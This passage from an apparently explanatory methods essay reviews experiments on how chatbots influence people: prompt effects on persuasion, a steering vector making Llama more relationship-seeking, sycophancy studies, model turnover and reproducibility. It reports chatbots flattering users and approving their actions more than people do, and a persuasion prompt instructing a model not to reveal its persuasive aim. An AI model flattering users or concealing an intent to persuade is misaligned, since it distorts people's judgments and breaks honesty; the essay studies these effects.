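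GPT-5 did respond to the instruction. The researchers had GPT-5.2 rate the conversations from 1 to 5 on ten persuasion strategies, and GPT-5's score for using sources and numbers rose from 1.8 to 4.8. Claude's rose from 2.3 to 4.6. But GPT-5 also asked people fewer questions about themselves and less often urged them to act, for instance by calling a representative. People changed their minds more in conversations with calls to action, which may help explain why GPT-5 did so well with the plain prompt. However, the calls to action may not have caused the change, because a chatbot may suggest action once someone already agrees.

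The two prompts differ in more than the request for information. The plain prompt includes an instruction to be concise, which the information prompt lacks. The information prompt also gives the model the role of a canvasser and includes an instruction not to reveal that it is trying to persuade. Any of these differences could have affected GPT-5 more than Claude. The experiments don't contradict the result from Canada and Poland, because banning facts is a different change from requesting extra ones. A chatbot may need some facts to persuade people but become no more persuasive by adding more.

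The four November results are a very small sample for a claim about models in general. The effects of the information prompt have a standard deviation of 5.9 points, part of which is chance error. Treating the models as a random sample gives an interval of about −11 to 8 points for the average effect, so the prompt could help or harm the average model.

### What a sample of prompts would contain

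The standard-error formula for crossed models and prompts includes a term for prompts, but the prompts could be drawn from any of several populations. The narrowest is paraphrases of one instruction. A researcher could write ten versions of "use facts and evidence" and give all of them to every model. This would show whether a result depends on the wording. The paraphrases can be treated as a random factor because the researcher is not interested in any particular version.

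The Yale experiments used one wording of each instruction for each issue and side. Suppose that a prompt's effect varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between two prompts with equally good strategies would then have a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or 2.8 points, which is about as much as Claude gained from the information prompt in November. Averaging over five wordings of each prompt would reduce this to 1.3 points. Rewording could also affect some models more than others, so testing paraphrases would help to show whether GPT-5 responds badly to requests for information in general or only to this wording.

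Paraphrases of one instruction provide no evidence about other strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values. To study both wording and strategy, researchers can write several paraphrases of the instruction for each strategy and give all of them to every model. Strategy is then a fixed factor, paraphrases are nested within strategies, and both are crossed with models.

If a researcher revises a prompt until GPT argues well and then gives the same prompt to Claude and Llama, the comparison favours GPT. Comparing models on their own best prompts can change the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads GPT-5 by about 3 points when the two Yale prompts are combined, but with the better prompt for each model, GPT-5 scores 20.4 points and Claude scores 20.3.

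For claims about misuse, prompts tuned to each model are more relevant, since a campaign would adapt its instructions to the model it had. The referee for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* made a similar point, calling the researchers' carefully written instructions contrived compared with how political operatives might push a model's limits. A fair comparison would tune the prompts for every model by the same amount and then test the chosen prompts on new participants, because the best of several prompts in a pilot study is usually ahead partly by luck.

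## Relationship-seeking and flattering chatbots: varying one trait inside one model

The Yale experiments gave the same prompt to several models, but the models differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why GPT-5 responded so badly to it. Another approach is to change one trait in a single model, see how people react, and then measure how strongly other models show that trait. Researchers have used roughly this approach to study two traits, behaving like a friend and flattering the user.

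### Making Llama warmer or colder

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* is about relationship-seeking in chatbots, which means joking, claiming to have feelings or life experiences, and seeming personally invested in the user. A relationship-avoiding chatbot is cold and formal.

The researchers used the open model Llama-3.1-70B because they needed access to its internal calculations. Each layer of a language model represents text as long lists of numbers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to those numbers at one layer. The researchers trained the vector on about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking reply and one relationship-avoiding reply. Training changed only the vector, adjusting it until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more probable and subtracting it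 made relationship-avoiding replies more probable.

A multiplier, λ, sets the dose. Setting λ to 1 adds one full copy of the vector, −0.5 subtracts half a copy, and 0 leaves Llama unchanged. The main experiments used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

A prompt can also make a chatbot warmer, but participants can undo the effect by asking the chatbot to change its manner. When simulated users did this, the prompted models' scores dropped by about 4 points on a 10-point scale. The same requests shifted Llama's score by less than 0.25 points when the vector was applied at 1.5 times full strength.

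In the first of three experiments, all with UK adults, 297 people rated conversations at different doses. Perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with the dose, while coherence showed no such trend, so later participants were probably not just reacting to garbled text. In the second, 1,506 people talked to the model in one session, and most answered a follow-up survey about a month later. In the third, 2,028 people signed up to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the two positive doses with the two negative ones in the four-week experiment.

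| Outcome | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was (0–100) | +7.40 | 5.35 to 9.45 |
| How likeable it was (0–100) | +5.44 | 3.42 to 7.46 |
| How helpful it was (0–100) | +0.22 | −1.85 to 2.29 |
| Seeing it as a friend, not a tool (0–100) | +14.48 | 11.67 to 17.28 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship (0–100) | +5.83 | 3.20 to 8.46 |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
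| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |

The warmer versions' lead in engagement fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Yet people who used them felt about 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended, and this gap grew over the month. In the single-session experiment, the dose had no significant effect on people's later intention to seek AI companionship.

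Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower for the warmest version.

### Where released models lie on the scale

To measure relationship-seeking in other models, the researchers gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025. GPT-4.1 scored every reply from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points with each year of release (95% interval 0.69 to 1.21). The median model from 2025 scored about the same as Llama with λ at 0.28 (0.22 to 0.39).

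The trend comes from a mixed-effects regression with release date as the predictor and random intercepts for AI models and prompts. The intercepts for AI models matter because all 100 replies from one model share a release date. The interval is still probably somewhat too narrow because the regression has no random slopes for prompts and no term for the developer, although the researchers deliberately included successive versions from the same model families.

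The median 2025 model is only 0.28 units above ordinary Llama (zero), while the experiment's main comparison spans 1.5 units, from an average of −0.75 for the negative doses to 0.75 for the positive ones. If sadness changed linearly with dose, the 6-point difference across that span would imply a difference of about 1 point between the median model and ordinary Llama. The true figure could be larger, since the response peaks at 0.5. The researchers describe current models as closest to the dose with the greatest impact, but 0.28 is only slightly nearer to 0.5 than to 0, and its interval includes values nearer to 0.

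The spread of models matters as well as the median, and this interval does not describe it. If half of all models were at 0 and half at 1, the average dose would be 0.5, but no model would have the peak effect. A researcher should therefore read off the expected effect at each model's dose, then average the effects.

### Flattery in eleven models and one

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to agree with users, flatter them or approve of what they do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and several open models. On average, the models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also sided with the user in 51% of 2,000 disputes from an online forum where members had judged the user to be in the wrong.

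The first figure depends on the human baseline. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a letter about the article, Cheng and colleagues accept that any single baseline is imperfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement in each role.

Three experiments then tested how approval affects people. Participants received either approving or disapproving replies about a personal conflict. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated how much they were in the right and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise make amends. The table shows the effect of approval compared with disapproval.

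| Setting | People | Being in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a reply about an imagined dispute | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| The same, with the reply presented as coming from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Live chat about a real past dispute | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

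The article's abstract mentions 11 models and 2,405 participants, but the participants encountered only one of the models. According to the 2025 preprint with the same title, GPT-4o wrote the replies in the first experiment and ran the live chats. The second experiment reused eight of the first experiment's 16 texts, so it added participants but no new stimuli.

The live chats used two system prompts, one instructing GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other instructing it to treat them as the opposite. The researchers checked that the approving version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, so that condition is realistic. The disapproving version is much harsher than most chatbots. Without a neutral condition, the experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery making people self-righteous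 and how much from criticism making them apologetic.

### The hidden premise

Both projects suggest the same argument, that because increasing a trait in one model changes how people respond, other models with that trait must affect people in the same way.

When people are randomly assigned to versions of one model, the trait is not confounded with the model, because every version has the same size, knowledge and original training. Researchers use the same logic when they choose stimuli to rule out confounds or show the same face in every condition.

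The weakness lies between the second step and the conclusion. For a simple version with a straight-line response, let x_j be how strongly model j shows the trait:

effect of talking to model j = a_j + b_j × x_j

Here b_j is the effect of one more unit of the trait on the people who talk to model j, and a_j is the effect of everything else about the model. The experiment estimates b for a single model, and the survey estimates x for many. Using these estimates to calculate the trait's effect in all the surveyed models relies on the hidden assumption that b is the same in each.

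An effect found by varying a trait inside one model may not hold in other models. Flattery may influence people more when it comes from a model that seems competent. Two models can also get the same relationship-seeking score in different ways, one by joking and the other by claiming to have feelings.

Changing one trait may also change others. On a standard test, steering Llama from λ = −1.5 to 1.5 raised its sycophancy from 36.9% to 88.6%. Some of the effect of warmth in the experiments may therefore come from flattery. If another developer trained a warm model that readily disagreed with its users, b for that model would not include the effect of flattery.

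Two surveys suggest that the set of traits that change together differs between models. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measured sycophancy in 102 models from 17 companies and found no significant trend since 2024 (an estimated fall of 0.24 percentage points per year, p = 0.77). If warmth and sycophancy always rose together, as they did in Llama, sycophancy should have grown as new models became warmer. But this evidence is weak because the surveys used different prompts and measures and overlap only partly in time.

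Researchers could try to refute the premise by setting the trait to the same measured levels in models from several developers and randomly assigning people across all combinations of model and level. If more warmth increased people's attachment to Llama but reduced or did not change their attachment to a Gemini model, researchers could not predict a model's effect on people from its position on the scale. The information prompt in the Yale experiments produced a similar pattern, making GPT-5 less persuasive and Claude, if anything, more persuasive. Finding no difference between two or three models would support the premise only weakly.

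The test would be hard to run on the most popular chatbots. Steering requires access to a model's internal numbers, which outside researchers have only for open models. With other models they must rely on prompts, and the same prompt can change the trait by different amounts in different models. When the steering researchers wrote instructions for increasing levels of relationship-seeking, each step raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 1.83 points and GPT-4o's by 0.78.

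### Sycophancy experiments with more than one model

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people and four models. Short political conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. According to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), the first of these experiments used GPT-4o to discuss gun control, the second used GPT-5 for three other topics, and the third used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini.

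These results make it unlikely that the effect is specific to GPT-4o, but they are much weaker evidence about whether its size is the same in every model. The first two experiments differ in topic as well as model, so a difference between their results could come from either. The third had 1,183 people across three models and five conditions, or about 79 per combination if they were divided evenly. With groups that small, one model's effect could be considerably larger than another's without the difference being statistically significant.

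Conlon and Schwardmann ran a more precise test with 1,510 American participants. Each made ten decisions out of a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger or how much to invest in shares. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Before the final decision, they talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one prompted to be more sycophantic, or had no conversation. The study randomly assigned GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 within both chatbot conditions, so it tested an ordinary and a more sycophantic version of each model.

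The outcome was the gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. If flattery pushes people further the way they already lean, this gap should widen. With the ordinary prompt, conversations narrowed it by 0.24 standard deviations for GPT-5.2 and 0.18 for GPT-4o, and the difference between the models was not significant (p = 0.21). With the more sycophantic prompt, GPT-4o still narrowed the gap but GPT-5.2 did not, and the difference between the models was significant (p = 0.015).

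These figures give a rough estimate of b × x, the effect of the added sycophancy, for each model. If the comparison between models was equally precise under both prompts, the added sycophancy widened the gap by about 0.27 standard deviations with GPT-5.2 and 0.08 with GPT-4o. These effects differ by about 0.18, with an interval from roughly 0.05 to 0.32, so even two models from the same company seem to respond differently to the same prompt.

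This does not refute the premise, because the prompt may have increased sycophancy more in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o. In that case x would differ and b could still be the same. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to divide each model's effect by the measured change in its sycophancy.

The dose may also explain why two studies disagree about whether users like flattery. Cheng and colleagues compared a disapproving chatbot with a sycophantic one, and found that people preferred the sycophantic one and were more willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot, which already flatters users, with a more sycophantic one, and found that people rated the more sycophantic one slightly less useful and less enjoyable. Both results would follow if people's liking for flattery rises at first and then levels off or falls, as their liking for warmth did with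 Llama.

### A harmful trait in a helpful model

Even if the hidden premise were true, knowing a trait's effect would not be enough to work out a model's effect. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's initial leaning. Adding sycophancy pushed people's choices further apart than they were with the ordinary chatbot. Yet compared with no conversation, the ordinary chatbot brought choices closer together by 0.22 standard deviations (interval 0.15 to 0.28), probably because it also gave people useful information. On tasks with a correct answer, it made their decisions more accurate.

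In the equation, b × x widened the gap, but the term a narrowed it by more. Researchers who knew only that sycophancy widens the gap and that the chatbot was sycophantic would have wrongly predicted a wider gap. When Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, mainly from economics, psychology and computer science, 82% expected the gap to widen if the chatbot was sycophantic. The survey may have encouraged this answer by asking about sycophancy first.

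Rathje and colleagues' experiments seem to show a similar contrast. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary, standard chatbots did not affect political attitudes, but chatbots prompted to be sycophantic or disagreeable sometimes did.

The live chats about personal conflicts had no control group without AI, so we cannot tell from them whether people would have been more willing to apologize if they had never consulted a chatbot. The four-week steering experiment had no such group either. Its closest equivalent is the group that had only one session, but people were not randomly assigned between the two experiments. Adding a control group without AI would give the total effect of Llama at each dose. The average effect of AI also depends on a_j for every other model, which steering Llama does not measure.

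## Model turnover: what old systems can say about new ones

Most of the experiments on warmth and flattery used Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o, which came out in 2024. Readers usually want to know about the models they use now or will use next year, and the gap between those models and the tested ones keeps growing. On 18 November 2026 Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found it slightly more capable than Gemini 4 Carbon, released three weeks earlier, and about 17% cheaper per task. Earlier in the year Google took 106 days to release four of its smaller Flash models, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026).

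### How old the tested models are

Iacono measured the delay in 40 studies of generative AI that appeared between 18 July 2025 and 17 July 2026. Iacono selected the studies purposively, to cover many tasks and types of publication, rather than at random. An AI model helped find candidates, and Iacono opened and coded each one, redirecting the search whenever a discipline or type of model seemed to be missing. The counts therefore describe only these 40 studies and are not estimates of rates across the field.

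For each study, Iacono counted the days from the public release of the newest model tested to the study's appearance. This count understates the delay when most of the analysis used older models. It can also overstate the delay, because a label such as "ChatGPT" gets the release date of the model family even if the company was serving a later version.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median age of the newest model, all 40 studies | 281 days (middle half 75 to 478) |
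| Median age, 25 journal articles | 395 days |
| Median age, 14 preprints | 56 days |
| Tested a model family that already had a successor | 35 of 40 |
| Gave a dated or equally precise identifier | 7 of 40 |
| Repeated some of the work with a successor | 3 of 40 |

Peer review does not explain all of the delay. One journal published an article three days after accepting it, and the newest model in it was still about 287 days old. In three preprints posted on 15 July 2026, the newest models were 455 to 722 days old. At its recent pace, Google could release more than twenty models in 281 days, the median delay.

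*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the capability of the models in thousands of papers with that of the best model available when the researchers ran their tests. The median paper was 10.45 points behind on an index of general capability, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap grew by about 4 points a year. But only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of testing, so the study had to estimate most of the dates. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Either the estimated dates inflate the gap or researchers who report dates also tend to use newer models.

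An estimated 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" as a category. Most of these papers test what models can do, so the estimate may not hold for experiments on how models affect people.

### When the tested model disappears

Companies eventually withdraw most commercial models, though a model may still be available after it has a successor. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, found 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of 5,242 papers. In 41.6% of the mentions, the company had retired the model or planned to retire it within two years of the paper's publication. In 2.9%, the company had retired the model before the paper was published. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, 16 months after its release, and a third of the 172 papers that used it were published after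 that.

These percentages exclude abstracts that name only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", and those studies are even harder to repeat. The share is likely to rise, because OpenAI had not yet set a retirement date for GPT-4o, which appears in about 1,300 of the papers.

Withdrawing a model can also interrupt a study. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024) asked 120 students who had taken one programming course to describe tasks in plain English to Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code. Halfway through, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw Codex within a week. The researchers would have had to stop early or give the remaining students a different model, which would have confounded the model with the date of the session. After public protest, OpenAI postponed the withdrawal to early 2024, and the study finished with Codex.

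The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which moved opinion most in the 19-model persuasion study, is also no longer available. Wu (2026) reports in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI gave programmers access to it under the label "chatgpt-4o-latest", removed that label in February 2026 and has not released a dated copy. Outside researchers can no longer repeat the experiment with the same model.

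GPT-4o had also changed while it was in service. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update that had made the model too flattering. By September, ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of an emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. A researcher who asked participants to use GPT-4o in ChatGPT for emotional support that autumn could not be sure which model had replied to them.

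Participants are unlikely to notice such changes. In *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025), participants matched historical photographs over eight rounds, using search results from an old or a new facial-recognition model. The model was chosen at random for each round, and participants were not told which one it was. They struggled to detect the switches, although the choice of model affected their behaviour and performance. Changes to a chatbot may be easier to notice, but a study that relies on complaints from participants to detect updates will probably miss some.

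### Why turnover differs from sampling error

Researchers can reduce ordinary sampling error by testing more models, such as ten of this year's chatbots instead of four. But if the claim is about next year's chatbots, a larger sample of this year's would still come from a different population, and next year's can't be sampled yet. A random effect treats the next model as if it came from the same population as those already tested. That assumption fails if effects drift over time.

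In a hypothetical example, a company releases a model every six months, and the models' effect on opinion rises by 2 percentage points a year. Each model's effect also differs slightly from this trend. So many people talk to each model that sampling people adds no noticeable error.

| Released | Jan 2023 | Jul 2023 | Jan 2024 | Jul 2024 | Jan 2025 | Jul 2025 | Jan 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
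| Effect (pp) | 6.5 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 10.5 | 10.0 | 12.5 |

The average effect is 9.0 pp and the standard deviation is 2.27 pp. A researcher who treats the seven models as a random sample gets this prediction interval for a new one:

9.0 ± 2.45 × 2.27 × √(1 + 1/7), or 3.1 to 14.9 pp.

The release date does not appear in the calculation, so the interval is the same for a model from 2027 as for one from 2028. The alternative is a regression like the one on training computation in the persuasion studies, with release date as the predictor. The fitted line rises by 2 pp a year and stands at 12 pp in January 2026. The unexplained standard deviation is only 0.77 pp, because most of the 2.27 came from the drift. The prediction interval becomes:

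predicted effect ± 2.57 × 0.77 × √(1 + 1/7 + d²/S)

In this formula, d is the number of years between the new model's release and the average release date of the seven tested models, July 2024. S, the sum of the tested models' squared distances in years from that date, is 7. The interval widens as d grows because an error in the slope shifts the prediction more the further it is from the data.

| New model released in | Interval from a random effect (pp) | Interval from the trend (pp) |
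|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 3.1 to 14.9 | 11.2 to 16.8 |
| January 2028 | 3.1 to 14.9 | 12.6 to 19.4 |

If the drift continues, the expected effect is 14 percentage points in January 2027 and 16 in January 2028. About nine in ten models released in January 2028 would then have effects above even the interval from the random effect, which is much the wider of the two. Adding more models from 2023 to 2026 would make this worse by narrowing the interval around an outdated average.

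The trend's interval for 2028 allows for error in the slope but assumes that the line continues. It may not, since people's opinions can only move so far and companies can change what a model will do. GPT-5.2's refusal to argue for conspiracy theories, for example, was a sudden break that no line through its predecessors would have predicted. If the drift had stopped in January 2026, with models staying at about 12 pp, the trend's interval would be too high, while the interval from the random effect would still contain the correct value.

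Most experiments on influence cannot estimate a drift because they test models from about the same date. Three models released in the same month show how much models of the same age differ, which in the example would suggest a standard deviation of about 0.77 pp. They don't show the drift, so an interval based on them will be far too narrow for models released two years later.

### People change as well

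Fitting the line to combined experiments from different years, each with the models of its time, would confound the models' release dates with the test dates and with changes in the people tested.

Nguyen and colleagues saw this within a single project. OpenAI released ChatGPT between their pilot in late 2022 and their main study, which recruited students from March to July 2023. Students who took part in the last month did significantly better than earlier ones, although all of them used the same version of Codex. The later students may have gained some skill from using ChatGPT, or they may have taken their programming course more recently. Comparing the early sessions with a later study of a newer model would therefore have overstated how much the newer model improved results.

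People might also become harder to influence as they get used to AI. If newer models are more influential, the two changes could cancel out, and a series of experiments would show no change. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) summarizes interviews by Paskov and colleagues with 16 researchers who had run trials of AI assistance in fields such as biosecurity, education and work. The problems these researchers described include shifting user baselines, fast-changing models, uneven experience with AI, and participants' access to other AI tools during the trial. If people in the control group start using a new chatbot on their own, the measured effect shrinks even though the tested model is the same.

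### Results that age quickly and results that may last

Iacono distinguishes a model's age from a conclusion's "claim currency", meaning how well the evidence still supports the conclusion after models and products have changed. On this view, accuracy scores, rankings and statements about what AI cannot do need checking after every major release. Refusals and tool use can change with any product update. Findings about trust, learning or the adoption of AI at work may last longer, because they depend partly on people and institutions. Iacono proposes these distinctions but has not tested them as a schedule for when findings expire.

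If the proposal holds for experiments on influence, effect sizes and rankings should go out of date quickly, while people's response to a given trait may last. For example, if people respond to flattery the same way from one generation of models to the next, researchers can work out the effect of a new model's flattery by measuring how much it flatters, which requires prompts but no participants. They would still need a new experiment to learn the effect of everything else about the model.

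There is some evidence that effect sizes change as newer models replace older ones. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares trials of whether AI helps people with tasks relevant to biological and other weapons. A 2024 trial with 15 teams found no significant benefit over web search alone, while a 2026 study of 57 novices found that AI made them 4.16 times as accurate. The tasks and designs differed as well as the models, so the comparison does not show how much of the change came from better models. The ranking of models also changed in the Yale experiments. With the plain prompt, Claude was the most persuasive in August 2025 and GPT was in November, after both companies had released successors, though the November experiment also changed which side the models argued for.

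Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tested the division between size and pattern more directly. They had four newer models answer 2,000 messages that people had sent to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 then judged both the old and the new answers, and found failures in 41.7% of the originals and under 10% of the newer ones. The kinds of failure kept roughly the same proportions. The most common were still answers after which the user would leave, answers to a different question from the one intended, and confident errors.

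The test's design weakens this evidence of stability. Potts and Sudhof call a failure invisible if the user gives no sign of a problem, and they found that most failures were still invisible with the newer models. But each exchange in this test contained a single user message, so users had no chance to complain. In the original data, only about half of failures were invisible when conversations had several turns. Single exchanges also leave little room for failures that develop over a conversation, such as drifting off the goal. In addition, one of the tested models was also the judge. Some finer details did change with the newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave people more than they had asked for in 27.9% of its answers, compared with 17.2% for the old models.

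The experiments on beliefs provide evidence against a division between effect sizes that change from model to model and responses to traits that stay stable. Some effect sizes have lasted. Dialogues with GPT-5.2 reduced conspiracy beliefs about as much as those with GPT-4 Turbo had, and the persuasive models of 2026 did roughly as well as one would have predicted from those of early 2025. Responses to a trait, however, have not always been stable. The same flattering prompt pushed people's choices further apart with GPT-5.2 than with GPT-4o, although the prompt may have made GPT-5.2 more flattering than GPT-4o. In the quiz experiments, people followed the models' misleading advice less as the quiz went on, so a response can change within ten questions, let alone between generations of models.

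The division is therefore a sensible way to decide what to check first, but it doesn't justify skipping any checks. A claim about how people respond to flattery is more likely to hold for new models if researchers have already found the response with several models and in people with different experience of AI.

### Identifiers and open weights

The easiest remedy is to report a dated identifier. Wolfrath and colleagues want journals to require a full version string, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, much as clinical studies report a drug's lot number. Iacono would also require the prompts, settings, tools and dates of testing, plus a short note at acceptance about which successors have appeared and which conclusions they might affect. Reporting all of this would take little more than an extra paragraph.

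But recording the identifier of the model a study used doesn't preserve the model, and some deployments have no identifier. Iacono used GPT-5.6 Sol Pro through ChatGPT to help with the audit, but could not find out exactly which build had produced the responses.

Open weights solve the problem of preservation, because anyone with a copy of the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can run the same model years later. When a study needs to remain repeatable, Wolfrath and colleagues recommend storing the weights in a permanent archive alongside the article. After their experience with Codex, Nguyen and colleagues advised other researchers not to use proprietary models at all. They had already used an open model for part of their analysis, because generating 200 programs from each of more than 2,000 student prompts would have been very expensive with Codex.

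To use an archived open model, researchers need powerful computers and may have to accept a weaker model. Most people use commercial chatbots, so findings about an archived open model's influence may not generalize well to the systems people use. Repeating an experiment on a stored model shows whether the original result was sound, or whether people have changed, but it still tests an old model.

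Old models can still be relevant, however, because the newest model may not be the one people talk to. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users objected and the company restored GPT-4o for another six months. Wu analyzed 61,846 posts from the campaign to keep it, many of which treated GPT-5 as an inadequate replacement. People who post under a campaign's hashtag are not typical users, so the posts cannot show how many users overall agreed.

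### Bridging tests and standing panels

A bridging test runs an old and a new model side by side, with the same procedure and people from the same source. If model A moved opinion by 10 points in 2024 and model B moves it by 11 points in 2026, the newer model seems to add 1 point. But if the researchers also rerun model A in 2026 and it moves opinion by only 8 points, model B is ahead by 3 points, and model A's 2-point drop reflects a change in the people, the topics or the setting. This only works if model A still exists, which is the strongest argument for including at least one open model in every experiment.

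Iacono suggests a "sentinel bridge" to limit the work of rerunning a study on a new model. Researchers choose in advance a few cases most likely to alter the conclusion, such as difficult items or important failures, and rerun only those on the successor. They publish the result as a dated addendum, whether or not it agrees with the original, and leave the first analysis unchanged.

This suits tests of what models write, where an extra case costs almost nothing, but it is much less suited to experiments on people. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, a study needs about 2,450 people per model for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2 points between two models. Adjusting for each person's first rating lowers that to about 610 if the first rating explains three quarters of the variance. A smaller bridge could show that an effect has collapsed, for example because the new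 model refuses the task, but it could easily miss a moderate change.

A standing panel would repeat the test on a schedule. For example, every six months a research group could recruit new people from the same source and assign them to the most used current chatbots and one archived open model. The archived model would show any change in the people, and the others would show the drift in what the public uses. Five models with 610 people each, tested twice a year, would require 6,100 people annually before adding a control group. Asking the same people each time would be cheaper, but they would get used to the task. The topics would also age, since voters' views on a policy change once it becomes law. The panel would need funding for years, even if the results stayed the same.

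### One study, one configuration

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter limit on what a single experiment can support. Its 33 guidelines treat each study as evidence about one configuration of model, task, people and setting, not about the effects of AI in general. They recommend that researchers keep the same model version for the whole trial and monitor its behaviour for changes. Reviewers can also check each conclusion against the guidelines' template for stating a result. A conclusion that does not fit the template probably claims too much.

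If a year-long trial fixes the model version, participants will spend the last months with a model that feels dated compared with the one on their phones, and they may use or trust it less. Allowing updates keeps the trial realistic but mixes several treatments in one estimate. A compromise is to fix the version in stages and randomly assign some participants to stay on the old one after each change, which makes every update a small bridging test.

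Nobody has yet shown that following the guidelines improves research, and the preregistration, large samples and detailed records they require may be too much for small teams. The guidelines also do not settle how to combine results from different studies. A hundred careful studies of single configurations will reveal a trend only if enough of them share topics and outcome measures.

### From chat windows to agents

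Every method so far assumes that the next model will do the same kind of thing as the last. In the persuasion experiments, a person reads what a chatbot writes, thinks about it and then records their opinion on a slider. AI agents can now send messages, choose products and make purchases through a person's accounts. They can influence what someone buys or whom they answer without changing that person's opinions, because the person may never see the options the agent rejected.

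A trend fitted to release dates describes how far newer chatbots move opinions in conversation, so it does not extend to a shopping agent, which has no value on that scale. The prediction interval for a new model does not cover such an agent for the same reason. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* acknowledges that more autonomous systems may alter how people and AI interact in ways it cannot fully anticipate.

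Some older findings may still apply where an agent has to ask for approval. If it gives reasons for booking a particular flight, research on how people respond to facts or flattery is relevant. For actions the agent takes without asking, researchers need to measure new outcomes, such as the money spent, the sellers chosen and how often people reverse a decision. They also need a comparison group that faces the same choices without an agent.
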